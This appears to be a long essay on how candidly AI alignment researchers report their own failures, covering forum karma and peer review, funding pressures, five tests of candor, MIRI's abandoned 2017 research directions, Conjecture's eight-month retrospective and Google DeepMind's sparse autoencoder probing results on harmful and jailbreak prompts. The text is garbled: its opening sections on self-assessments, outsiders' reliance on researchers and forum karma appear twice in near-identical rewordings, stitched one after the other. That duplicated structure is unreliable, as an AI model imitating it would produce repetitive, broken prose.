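# How candid alignment researchers are about their own failures, and how the field responds

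## What a public self-assessment is and how to judge its candor

AI alignment research is technical work to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may one day be far more capable than the people who build them. Alignment researchers work in universities, nonprofits, government institutes and the safety teams of AI companies. Some have published self-assessments, documents in which they judge the results of their own work, and a few of these say that the work failed. Other researchers and funders use self-assessments to decide what to work on and what to fund, so it matters how much the authors leave out.

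Most of the work belongs to a research agenda, which is a stated line of research with a reason why it should help make advanced AI safe. In unlearning, for example, researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to engineer viruses, from a trained model so that the model cannot use it or pass it on. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, sorts some 800 links by agenda. The review's *Methodology* page puts the number of agendas that year at about 70. It also acknowledges that the borders between them are loose, because an agenda may rest on similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". This looseness means that a team can close or drop a method while other people continue the agenda, and it is then unclear who owes the public an account.

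### Why outsiders depend on the researchers' word

In other areas of machine learning, outsiders can often follow progress through benchmark scores, which engineers use to adjust a model's training before testing it again. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why alignment has no such loop. Researchers want to know whether a very capable AI would act against people, but nobody can safely test this by putting one where it could do serious harm. They therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes that read a model's internal activity. They must then judge what a good score on a proxy implies about how a very capable AI would behave, and human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong. The paper is mainly about handing alignment research over to AI agents, but its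 warning also applies to human work. Bowkis and colleagues write that, at any given moment, the body of alignment research could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and the field might be unable to tell which.

Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three ideals that are all called alignment: an AI that reliably does its task, an AI that does not worsen harmful social trends, and an AI that does not pursue its own goals against human interests. These ideals can conflict. A project that reduces a chatbot's false statements makes it more reliable, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object that the project has made a possibly hostile system more competent. A shared measure would help, but according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the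 Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a benchmark for alignment would require a formal statement of the true objective, which researchers seldom have. So a team that reviews its own agenda usually also chooses the measure of success. The decisive test, whether a system far more capable than people turns out to be safe, has not yet happened.

### Forums, karma and peer review

Much alignment research first appears as posts on web forums, of which three matter most. LessWrong is a community site about reasoning and decision-making that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, started in 2009. A nonprofit runs it on donations. The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum for specialists in 2018. Its *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, puts the number of people who can post without review at 50 to 100, and everything they post also appears on LessWrong. The EA Forum,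 which dates from 2014, serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the forum.

All three sites rank writing by karma, the net score of readers' votes. In the EA Forum manual's example, one upvote (+1), three strong upvotes (+2 each) and one downvote (−1) make 6 karma from 5 votes. Strong votes count for more when the voter has more karma. On the scale that jimrandomh and others set out for LessWrong, which the EA Forum shares, a strong vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma and 16 from one with 500,000. LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, which may not be what they think is true. On comments, readers can register agreement separately, without affecting karma. One user complained in *Revisiting the karma system* that the weighting lets a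 small group decide what others see, and that scores inflate over time, so newer posts collect more points. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a self-assessment interested established members of the forum, but weak evidence that its authors told the whole story.

People disagree about whether forum discussion can substitute for peer review. The founders of the Alignment Forum thought that quick publication and distributed voting would serve the field better than journals. A commenter who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong agreed in a comment on *Publish or perish*, arguing that forum readers discuss papers openly and much faster than journal referees, who do so in private. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who announced a new journal for the field in *An Alignment Journal* in 2026, counter that forums sacrifice certification of quality for speed, and that attention on them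 follows fashion. Both sides have a point about ordinary research, but I doubt the choice matters as much for self-assessments, because commenters and referees alike can examine only what researchers disclose.

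## What a public self-assessment is and how to judge its candor

AI alignment research is technical work that aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems that may be far more capable than their builders. The researchers work in universities, nonprofits, government institutes and the safety teams of AI companies. Some of them have published self-assessments, which are documents in which they judge the results of their own work, and in a few of these they say that the work failed. Other researchers and funders use self-assessments to decide what to work on and what to pay for, so it matters how much the authors leave out.

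Most of the work belongs to a research agenda, which is a stated line of research with a reason why it should help make advanced AI safe. In the unlearning agenda, for example, researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, from a trained model, because a model cannot use or pass on knowledge it no longer has. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, sorts some 800 links by agenda. The review's *Methodology* page counts about 70 agendas and says their borders are loose, because an agenda may rest on similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". This can make it unclear who owes the public an account when a team closes or drops a method but other people continue the agenda.

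### Why outsiders depend on the researchers' word

In other areas of machine learning, an outsider can often follow progress without asking anyone, because engineers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and score it again. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why alignment has no such loop. Researchers want to know whether a very capable AI would act against people, but nobody can safely test this by putting one where it could do serious harm. They therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes that read a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge what a good score on a proxy implies about how a very capable AI would behave, and human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong. The paper is mainly about handing alignment research over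 to AI agents, but its warning also applies to research done by humans. Bowkis and colleagues write that at any given moment the body of alignment research could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and the field might be unable to tell which.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that are all called alignment: an AI that reliably does its task, an AI that does not worsen harmful social trends, and an AI that does not steer the world toward ends people would reject. These ideals can conflict. A project that reduces a chatbot's false statements succeeds by the first ideal, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object that it made a possibly hostile system more competent.

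A shared benchmark would make self-assessments easier to judge, but *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a benchmark for alignment would require a formal statement of the true objective, which researchers can rarely supply. So a team that reviews its own agenda often chooses how to measure success and also reports the result. The decisive test, whether a system far more capable than people turns out to be safe, has not happened yet.

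### Forums, karma and peer review

Much alignment research appears as posts on web forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community site about reasoning and decision-making. A nonprofit runs it on donations. The LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum for specialists in 2018. According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, 50 to 100 people can post there without review. Everything they post also appears on LessWrong. The EA Forum, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, serves the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

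All three sites score writing by karma, the net total of readers' votes. In the EA Forum manual's example, one upvote (+1), three strong upvotes (+2 each) and one downvote (−1) make 6 karma from 5 votes. A strong vote's weight rises with the voter's karma. On the scale that jimrandomh and others set out for LessWrong, which the EA Forum shares, a strong vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma, and 16 from one with 500,000.

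LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, not what they think is true. On comments, readers can register agreement separately, without affecting karma. One user complained in *Revisiting the karma system* that vote weighting lets a small group decide what others see, and that scores inflate over time, which favors recent posts. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a self-assessment interested established members of the forum, but weak evidence that it gives a full account.

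People disagree about whether forum discussion can stand in for peer review. The Alignment Forum's founders expected quick publication and distributed voting to serve the field better than journals. A commenter on *Publish or perish* who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong agreed, writing that experts discuss journal articles in private, while forum readers do so openly and much faster. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who announced a new journal for the field in *An Alignment Journal* (2026), counter that forums generally give up certifying quality and that attention on them follows trends and hype.

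The choice between forum comments and journal review may matter less for self-assessments than either side suggests, since commenters and referees both mostly examine what the authors show them. The new Alignment Journal invites negative results, including attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the authors can state, but it rejects essays about agendas unless they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Most self-assessments will therefore probably stay on the forums.

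### Who pays

Alignment researchers get their income from philanthropy, AI companies and government. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. AI companies employ their own safety teams, and governments pay for bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some funding combines these sources. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers of the UK institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Coefficient Giving even funded Arb Research's catalogue of agendas.

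Funder dependence is the share of a researcher's or organization's income that one funder could withdraw. When that share is high, the readers of a self-assessment may include the person who decides whether the people who wrote it have jobs next year.

### Kinds of self-assessment

A progress report describes what researchers did over some period and what they plan next, usually while the work is still going on. One example is Steven Byrnes's *My AGI safety research—2024 review, '25 plans*, which he announced in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*.

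Researchers write a postmortem to explain why work stopped or failed. In 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a pioneer of alignment research, conceded that its main research push had largely failed. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts, and said it would give them lower priority.

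A pivot announcement mainly presents a new direction and reviews the old one in passing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is an example. According to the *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the approach turns away from completely reverse-engineering models and toward light tools for concrete safety problems.

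In a review of a whole field, an author judges many people's work at once. John Wentworth, for example, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most researchers work on easy problems instead of important ones.

Titles are a poor guide to these differences. Wentworth's subtitle contains the word "postmortem", although the essay is mostly about other people's research, and the DeepMind team labelled its negative results a "progress update". The distinction still affects what a reader can expect. Researchers announcing a pivot have a new project to recommend, and a short, graceful account of the old one helps them do it. Wentworth could be harsh with little harm to his own record.

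Organizations and funders produce two related kinds of document. A mistakes page is a standing public list that an organization keeps of its own errors. A lookback is a funder's published comparison of how a past grant turned out with what the funder expected when it made the grant.

### Candor and the five tests

Candor is how fully a self-assessment discloses what its authors know that counts against them. Sincerity is a lower bar. Authors are sincere if they believe what they write, and sincere authors can still omit the one number that would have changed a reader's mind, often with no wish to deceive anybody. Since a reader cannot see what the authors know, candor is hard to observe directly. Five questions get at it from outside:

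1. Do the authors name a specific claim of theirs that was wrong?
2. Do they judge the work by a standard that they stated beforehand?
3. Can an outsider check the evidence?
4. Do they say what the failure cost and who decided?
5. Did they publish when it could still hurt them?

An admission such as "We expected our method to work on larger models, and it did not" identifies the claim that failed, which "We were too optimistic" does not. The most useful admission concerns a crux, a belief that would change a person's decision if it were false, because other researchers can use it to decide whether they should change course too.

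Stating a standard beforehand keeps authors from choosing a flattering one after they see the results. MacKinlay and Riedel partly did this when they announced their journal. They wrote that it could fail, for instance by becoming a bottleneck for people chasing status, and promised to publish turnaround times, reviewer load and author satisfaction. But they named no figure at which they would give up, which leaves them some room to interpret the numbers favorably.

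Checkable evidence means data, code or enough detail to repeat the work. For a new method, it also means a comparison with a baseline, the simplest existing method that does the same job. Theorists can publish the failed proof or the counterexample. Company researchers may be forbidden to share their data, in which case the omission isn't their fault, but readers still can't check their claims.

A full self-assessment covers how much money and how many years the work took, and which projects people gave up in the meantime. It also covers who decided to start the work and who decided to continue it, since a team may learn that something is failing long before it stops. Research papers have no customary place for this information, so authors have to make an extra effort to include it.

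Timing is the hardest criterion to judge. An admission carries little risk once the grant is spent and the staff have moved on, and it can even benefit the people making it. Strategic repositioning is the practice of admitting a past error mainly to gain standing, money or recruits for the next project, and from outside it can look just like honesty. An admission is more convincing if it was published before a pending decision, such as a grant renewal or a hire, that it could have turned against its authors.

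These five counts can't prove that a self-assessment is candid or that it isn't. Authors can pass on all five and still hide a worse failure, and two people who began a project out of curiosity may never have stated a standard to fall short of.

### An invented example

Suppose four researchers spend two and a half years on a probe that should detect when a language model is lying. They then post the following:

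> Looking back, we were too optimistic about lie detection. The problem was harder than we thought, and we learned a great deal from it. We are grateful to everyone who gave us feedback. From January we will work on monitoring AI agents, where we think we can do more good.

The group's members believe what they wrote. Suppose, though, that their grant application had promised a probe that would catch 90% of lies in models not used to develop it. The probe caught 61%, while the obvious baseline, asking the model whether it had lied, caught 64%. A junior member had found this out a year earlier, but the group's leader chose to continue, which cost another $700,000.

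The post makes no specific claim and leaves out the 90%, the data, the money and the leader's decision. Its only strength is its timing, because the group published it while a funder was still considering the group's next application and could have held even this mild admission against it. Every omission might have a decent motive. The leader may have thought old figures would bore people, and the others may have wanted to spare the leader. But nothing in the post would stop another team that is about to build the same probe, and two more sentences giving the three percentages and the date of the junior member's finding would have.

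### The selection problem

Readers can apply these tests only to published accounts. Suppose 20 agendas fail, five of the teams publish an account, and four of those accounts are candid. Then 80% of the published accounts are candid, but only 20% of the failures have a candid public account. The difference comes from the 15 teams that published nothing, and readers can't learn those teams' reasons from the other five accounts.

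Which researchers stay silent about their failures is probably not random, either. Wentworth imagines two newcomers to the field. Alice studies how to get a model to reveal what it knows, finds after a few months that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate between AIs, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Wentworth tells the story to explain why easy problems attract so many researchers, and critics reply that choosing tractable problems is often good sense. The story also suggests why failures like Alice's may go unrecorded. She has learned something the next person would want to know, but nothing in her new job rewards her for writing it up.

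Surveys of the field have the same limit. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety uses only public information and, by its own account, mostly captures work that people can already write a paper about. It keeps a "Graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive, and for most agendas with no recent public output, its team asked the people involved whether the review had missed anything. With a list like that, an investigator can partly get around the limit by starting with work that stopped and then looking for the document that explains why.

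## Research teams that declared their own programme a failure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Conjecture, a London startup, have both published documents in which their leaders judged that most of their recent research had fallen short. The leaders lost confidence after comparing what they had produced with what they thought the problem required, not because an experiment or failed proof forced them to. To learn from such a judgment, readers need to know the evidence behind it, and MIRI revealed much less of that evidence than Conjecture did.

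### MIRI's new directions of 2017

MIRI started in 2000 with a plan to build smarter-than-human AI itself, but within a few years it turned to how anyone could do so safely. In 2014 it published a research agenda for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoners. One of the problems is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent and is too large for it to model completely. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, the institute announced that it would continue this work and also explore new directions.

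Nate Soares (2018) gave the main public description of those directions a year later, in *2018 Update*. Soares was MIRI's executive director and had devised them with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. The central idea was to replace gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network's many internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors, which produces a system whose inner workings nobody designed. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely useful but easy to understand and steer from the start. It also hoped to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had tried that way. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

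Soares called the goal of MIRI's research "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares's example is adding 8 to infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but does not confuse a student today. It is hard to measure whether a team has become less confused, and Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, people would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Soares said MIRI's staff had ideas about which short-term feats would indicate progress, but the post does not list them. A list would have given readers a standard to judge the programme by later. Soares was confident about the programme, writing that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

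### The nondisclosure policy

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent AI research group to stop publishing all its findings.

Soares gave several reasons for keeping research private. A better theory of optimization might help people build more powerful AI, and it is hard to predict which insights will be dangerous in this way. Researchers who worried about this avoided whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where they knew that nothing would be shared without everyone's agreement. Writing for outsiders also takes time, and Soares doubted that they would get much from half-formed ideas. He compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's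 hundreds of pages of notes on electricity, which were far less useful to other people than the few equations that James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.

The post says frankly that MIRI expected to have more trouble finding collaborators and recruits, to get less feedback, and to make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support. Soares did not discuss what would happen if the research failed. Maxwell could read Faraday's notes, but other researchers cannot learn what to build on or avoid from a failed programme that stays private.

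About a year later, in December 2019, MIRI tried to raise $1 million and got $601,120, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists eight possible reasons, including low cryptocurrency prices, changes in US tax law and MIRI's nondisclosure policy. Several donors had told the institute that they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI did not know how much each reason had mattered.

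### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

Before 2020, MIRI's public reports on the new directions were hopeful. *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 "a great year" in which research "continued apace". When MIRI launched its December 2019 fundraiser, Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that the researchers felt less confused each week. They might notice, for instance, that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Soares admitted to having expected more exciting results by then, and predicted some "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to add about ten research staff to a team of 20 by the end of 2021.

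A year later MIRI published a very different assessment in a long update by Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer. Bourgon wrote in the second paragraph that MIRI had made "limited progress" in 2020 on the research its leadership had been most excited about, and further down quoted Soares, who wrote that the attempt to find new foundations for AI had "largely failed". In that month's newsletter, MIRI told subscribers that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was scaling the work back.

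These descriptions are compatible, but they would leave readers with different impressions, because a project can make less progress than expected and still be sound. Only Soares used the word "failed", and the descriptions likely to reach more people used milder wording. The newsletter did link to the full update and mention that MIRI was looking for approaches with better odds, so subscribers could work out that something had gone badly.

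Soares called the project a failure only in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, might arrive before such slow research produced useful results. They might have considered the same work promising if they had expected AGI to take a hundred years. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue the 2017 research directions.

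The update also makes a small omission by not mentioning Soares's prediction of exciting results reasonably soon, which was the closest thing the programme had to a public forecast. Bourgon did remind readers that in December 2019 the team had felt it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results.

### The money at the time of the admission

MIRI was seeking $1 million in donations when it published its hopeful 2019 assessment, but it was not fundraising when it admitted failure. By December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, against spending of slightly more than $7.4 million. It cited this strong support as a reason not to hold a winter fundraiser.

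Because of its timing, MIRI's admission put little money at immediate risk, so it is weaker evidence of candor than the same words would have been in the 2019 appeal. MIRI may have waited to tell donors the truth until it no longer needed them, but the record also fits the simpler explanation that another year of disappointing work changed people's minds. MIRI also said it skipped the fundraiser because it wanted to wait until it had firmer plans to offer, which reflects rather well on it.

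The admission does not seem to have hurt MIRI financially. The organisation received further major support in 2021 and did not run another fundraiser until December 2025.

### What MIRI has said since

In 2024 MIRI began to prioritise policy, communications and technical governance research over technical alignment research, according to its communications strategy from that year. Its new objective was to persuade major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems.

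The change also ended the older agenda. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would be "parting ways" with the institute. It said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Demski had been out of a job for over a month, after spending much of the year's research time on the process that led to the decision. MIRI was open about whose judgement had changed and why, but someone who read only its newsletter might have thought the separation was mutual.

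In December, MIRI (2024) treated the failure of 2020 as part of a much larger one, writing that alignment research, at MIRI and in the wider field, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". This may be true, and it is a harsh thing for a research institute to say about itself. But it is less specific than what Soares had written, and it does not explain why one attempt to replace gradient descent did not work.

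Later statements are even briefer on this point. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) summarised two decades in one sentence, describing technical research as its main focus until about 2022, and did not mention the 2017 directions. The appeal raised $3.4 million including matching funds, a record for the institute. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) adds that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had since given $10 million and an anonymous donor $2.9 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled the institute's reserves. But donors were funding a campaign against superintelligent AI, so their gifts are poor evidence that they reward admissions of failure.

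### What MIRI has not explained

Soares offered three possible causes for the failure: mistakes by the team, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the theory. The cause matters because a better team might try again if the first one made mistakes, but nobody should if the theory is flawed. Soares was candid in 2020 about being uncertain which it was, but the staff who stayed to rescue the work presumably learned something that would narrow it down. None of MIRI's later statements described above reports how the rescue went.

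They also leave out what the researchers built, what it did when they ran it, which of the early signs of progress appeared, and how much the work cost. MIRI's total spending was around $6 million in 2019 and peaked at $7.7 million in 2020. It called the 2017 directions its largest focus, so they probably cost several million dollars, but readers can't estimate the figure more precisely.

In the EA Forum comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a donor asked which projects had failed, which failures had been reasonable bets, and how MIRI had divided its budget among them. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion, answered that a "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". Sabien described it as an ambitious project in which many people pursued a speculative idea. The dates don't match those of the 2017 to 2020 programme, and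 Sabien did not say whether it was the same work. When asked for lessons, Sabien offered a few, such as that smaller and clearer projects succeed more often, and then apologized that they felt "sort of useless".

Secrecy may be only part of the reason for these gaps. Sabien wrote that MIRI doesn't publish full lists of its projects and budgets because it wants the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one, not because it fears speeding up AI. It mainly seeks donors who accept that.

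The original argument for secrecy may also have weakened since 2018, when Soares conceded that leaked insights would matter less if AGI was close, because they would have little time to influence how people built it. By 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky thought that time was short, so on this reasoning publishing had become less dangerous. MIRI could reply that it now wants governments to halt AI development, and that a long halt would give other people decades to exploit an alternative to gradient descent. This is a serious reply if the theory was sound, but there is less to hide if it was flawed. So the public can't properly judge the case for continued secrecy without knowing why the programme failed. MIRI could publish the number of person-years involved and its best guess among the three causes without giving away a technical idea.

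The silence may also discourage other researchers. One EA Forum post, *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, suggests that people are afraid to propose unusual ideas because they imagine that MIRI has already tried something, failed, and never written it up. The post reports an impression and has no survey data, but the effect is plausible, because when nobody knows which ideas MIRI tested, its failure can put people off far more ideas than it tested.

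### Conjecture's first eight months

Conjecture opened in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. That November, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They then went through the projects one at a time.

Conjecture's interpretability team had studied why single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things. It proposed studying polytopes instead, which are regions in the space of a network's internal activity, and found that they mixed unrelated things less than neurons did. But nobody could do anything new with the finding, and Leahy and colleagues called its current practical value "negligible". They also thought they had spent too long polishing the paper. Another group had spent months on a popular post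 that treats language models as simulators. The post may have sharpened some readers' intuitions, but experienced researchers did not find it helpful. Refine, a programme for independent researchers, was supposed to generate radically different research agendas but did not. Conjecture decided not to run it again and promised a separate postmortem the next day.

Conjecture also had a secrecy policy that required all employees to keep dangerous ideas private. It published the policy in the hope that other organizations would copy it. Leahy and colleagues reported that no other organization had publicly done so, and that they knew of only one that had privately adopted something similar.

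The leaders' most revealing admission was that for a few months they had put too much effort into making their research "legible to funders", and that this had made the work worse. They had polished their papers partly because they overestimated how much this would help them raise funds, and partly because they did not want to look foolish. Few research groups volunteer such information, which is useful for understanding how funding affects the choice of work.

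Admitting overall failure was less damaging to Conjecture than admitting the details. Its standard was results that would make people say "woah, that really works", and hardly anyone in alignment could claim such a result after eight months. Falling short of a goal that high can make a young company look ambitious. In the comments, Neel Nanda praised the post's "candour" and agreed that Conjecture had not yet got at the core of the problem. The post was also popular, with 180 karma shown on LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page.

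Conjecture published the post while it was hiring for more than nine positions and planning to seek more money from venture capitalists, so a bad review of its own work could have cost it recruits and investment. But its leaders also used the post to present faster research cycles, a new product arm and a sharper focus, so some of it may have been strategic repositioning. The details about polish and funders seem more than a sales pitch would need.

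Conjecture's leaders also promised an updated agenda that would combine interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools. In early 2023 the company turned instead to cognitive emulation, a proposal to build AI systems that reason in human-like steps that people can follow and limit. The proposal earned 195 karma, slightly more than the retrospective. Conjecture does not seem to have published a project-by-project review of cognitive emulation, though it has had much longer than eight months to judge it.

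### The five tests applied

| Test | MIRI, December 2020 | Leahy and colleagues, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific claim that was wrong | Partly. The hope for new foundations failed, but no technical idea is identified. | Yes for several projects, such as polytopes and Refine. |
| Standard stated beforehand | No. Soares's loose forecast of 2019 goes unmentioned. | Partly. Refine had a goal of its own, but the overall standard was vague. |
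| Evidence outsiders can check | No. The work is secret. | Mostly. The main papers and posts are public. |
| Cost and who decided | Partly. Soares and Yudkowsky are named, with total spending but no project cost. | Partly. The post mentions months of work but no sums, and rarely says who made a decision. |
| Published when it could hurt | Weakly. MIRI was not raising funds. | Partly. Conjecture was hiring and seeking investors, but also promoting new plans. |

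Conjecture does better than MIRI mainly because it had published most of the work before reviewing it. If its leaders had been too kind to the polytope paper, any reader could have pointed that out. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MIRI, because Conjecture had much less to give up. Its leaders were criticizing eight months of varied projects, and they kept several of the research areas in their plans. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on a programme they had helped invent, led for three years, and hired people specifically to work on.

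## Self-assessments that rest on a measured result

MIRI and Conjecture judged their own work inadequate without a single decisive test, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, had something closer to one. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders, the technique it had spent much of the previous year on, had performed worse than a far simpler baseline. Its members had invested heavily in the technique, designing two well-known variants and releasing Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

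### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each piece of text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple test of whether the activations contain particular information, such as whether the user wants to do harm. To build one, researchers label some prompts harmful or harmless, run the model on them and record the activations. They then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Such a probe is called "dense" because it can use every number. Training it takes little compute, but it detects only what the labels describe, and it is hard to tell from its weights what information it uses.

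A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small neural network that approximates the activations by adding up a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here h is the list of activations, b is a fixed offset, d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary's entries, and each z is the strength of one entry. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of entries, but training pushes nearly all the z values to zero for any given text while keeping the sum close to h. Researchers call the entries latents. They hoped each latent would stand for one concept that people can understand, such as legal language, so the active latents would list what the model was representing.

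Nobody has a true list of a model's concepts to compare with the dictionary, so developers often judged autoencoders by how closely they reproduced the activations with a given number of active latents. But an autoencoder can score well on that measure without helping anyone do anything new.

### The March 2025 experiment

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a test that would matter to people with no interest in interpretability. They chose to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to stop refusing. They expected probes built from a few latents to do better than dense probes on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe can fit accidental patterns in its training data, whereas a probe that uses only a few meaningful concepts, such as danger or violence, should not.

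The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 were "out of distribution", meaning they came from different sources and contained tricks absent from the training data. The tricks included two jailbreaks and some decoys, which paired harmful-looking text with an innocent request, such as listing synonyms for its key words.

The dense probe got 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 out of distribution, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one. Probes with a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but contrary to the team's prediction, they did worse than the dense probe out of distribution.

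The team worried that the autoencoders were at a disadvantage because it had not trained them on real chat responses. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to discard relevant information. A dense probe's out-of-distribution score fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 when the team trained it on an autoencoder's approximation of the activations instead of the originals.

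Smith and colleagues disclosed a fact that weakens their headline result. While inspecting latents, they noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. They cleaned up the data, which probably helped the dense probe too, and acknowledged that this slightly biased the comparison against sparse autoencoders. Their summary is also a little harsher than their detailed results, which show that five or more latents closed most of the gap.

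### A decision with several causes

The team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for now, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still expected them to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

The report called the probing results "not enough to pivot on their own". Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave more reasons in an exchange on X that Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, copied into the comments. Nanda cited failures on other practical tasks, including unlearning, and a growing list of technical defects. To Nanda, the few successes seemed niche or contrived, except for those in discovering things nobody was looking for. Nanda found it "kinda awkward" to present a broad change of mind alongside one experiment that had only contributed to it, and added that team members disagreed about how much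 that experiment should count.

A reader can still learn exactly how the two methods did on this task, which may be all that somebody building a detector of harmful prompts needs. Somebody deciding whether to keep working on sparse autoencoders learns less, because the team did not say how much each reason mattered to its decision. If someone found a serious bug in the probing experiment, outsiders couldn't be sure whether the team would reverse that decision, though Nanda's list suggests it would not. Most of the other evidence is in public papers, so readers can weigh it for themselves, but they can't reconstruct the disagreement inside the team.

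Marks also argued that even a flawless autoencoder might lose, because the experiment really tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they rely on only a few concepts. The team had partly conceded this in its report, writing that it was more confused than before about whether an ideal autoencoder should win. Nanda replied that a tool people justify on practical grounds should be useful for practical tasks, such as detecting harmful intent. Both arguments seem right. The result is weak evidence about whether autoencoders find a model's real concepts, but better evidence about whether they are worth using for this kind of work.

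### Checks by other researchers

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, then checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the test score. With plentiful data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

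The autoencoders did not benefit from conditions that should have favoured them. On average, they brought no improvement when training data was scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or the researchers deliberately corrupted some labels. On eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, they often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

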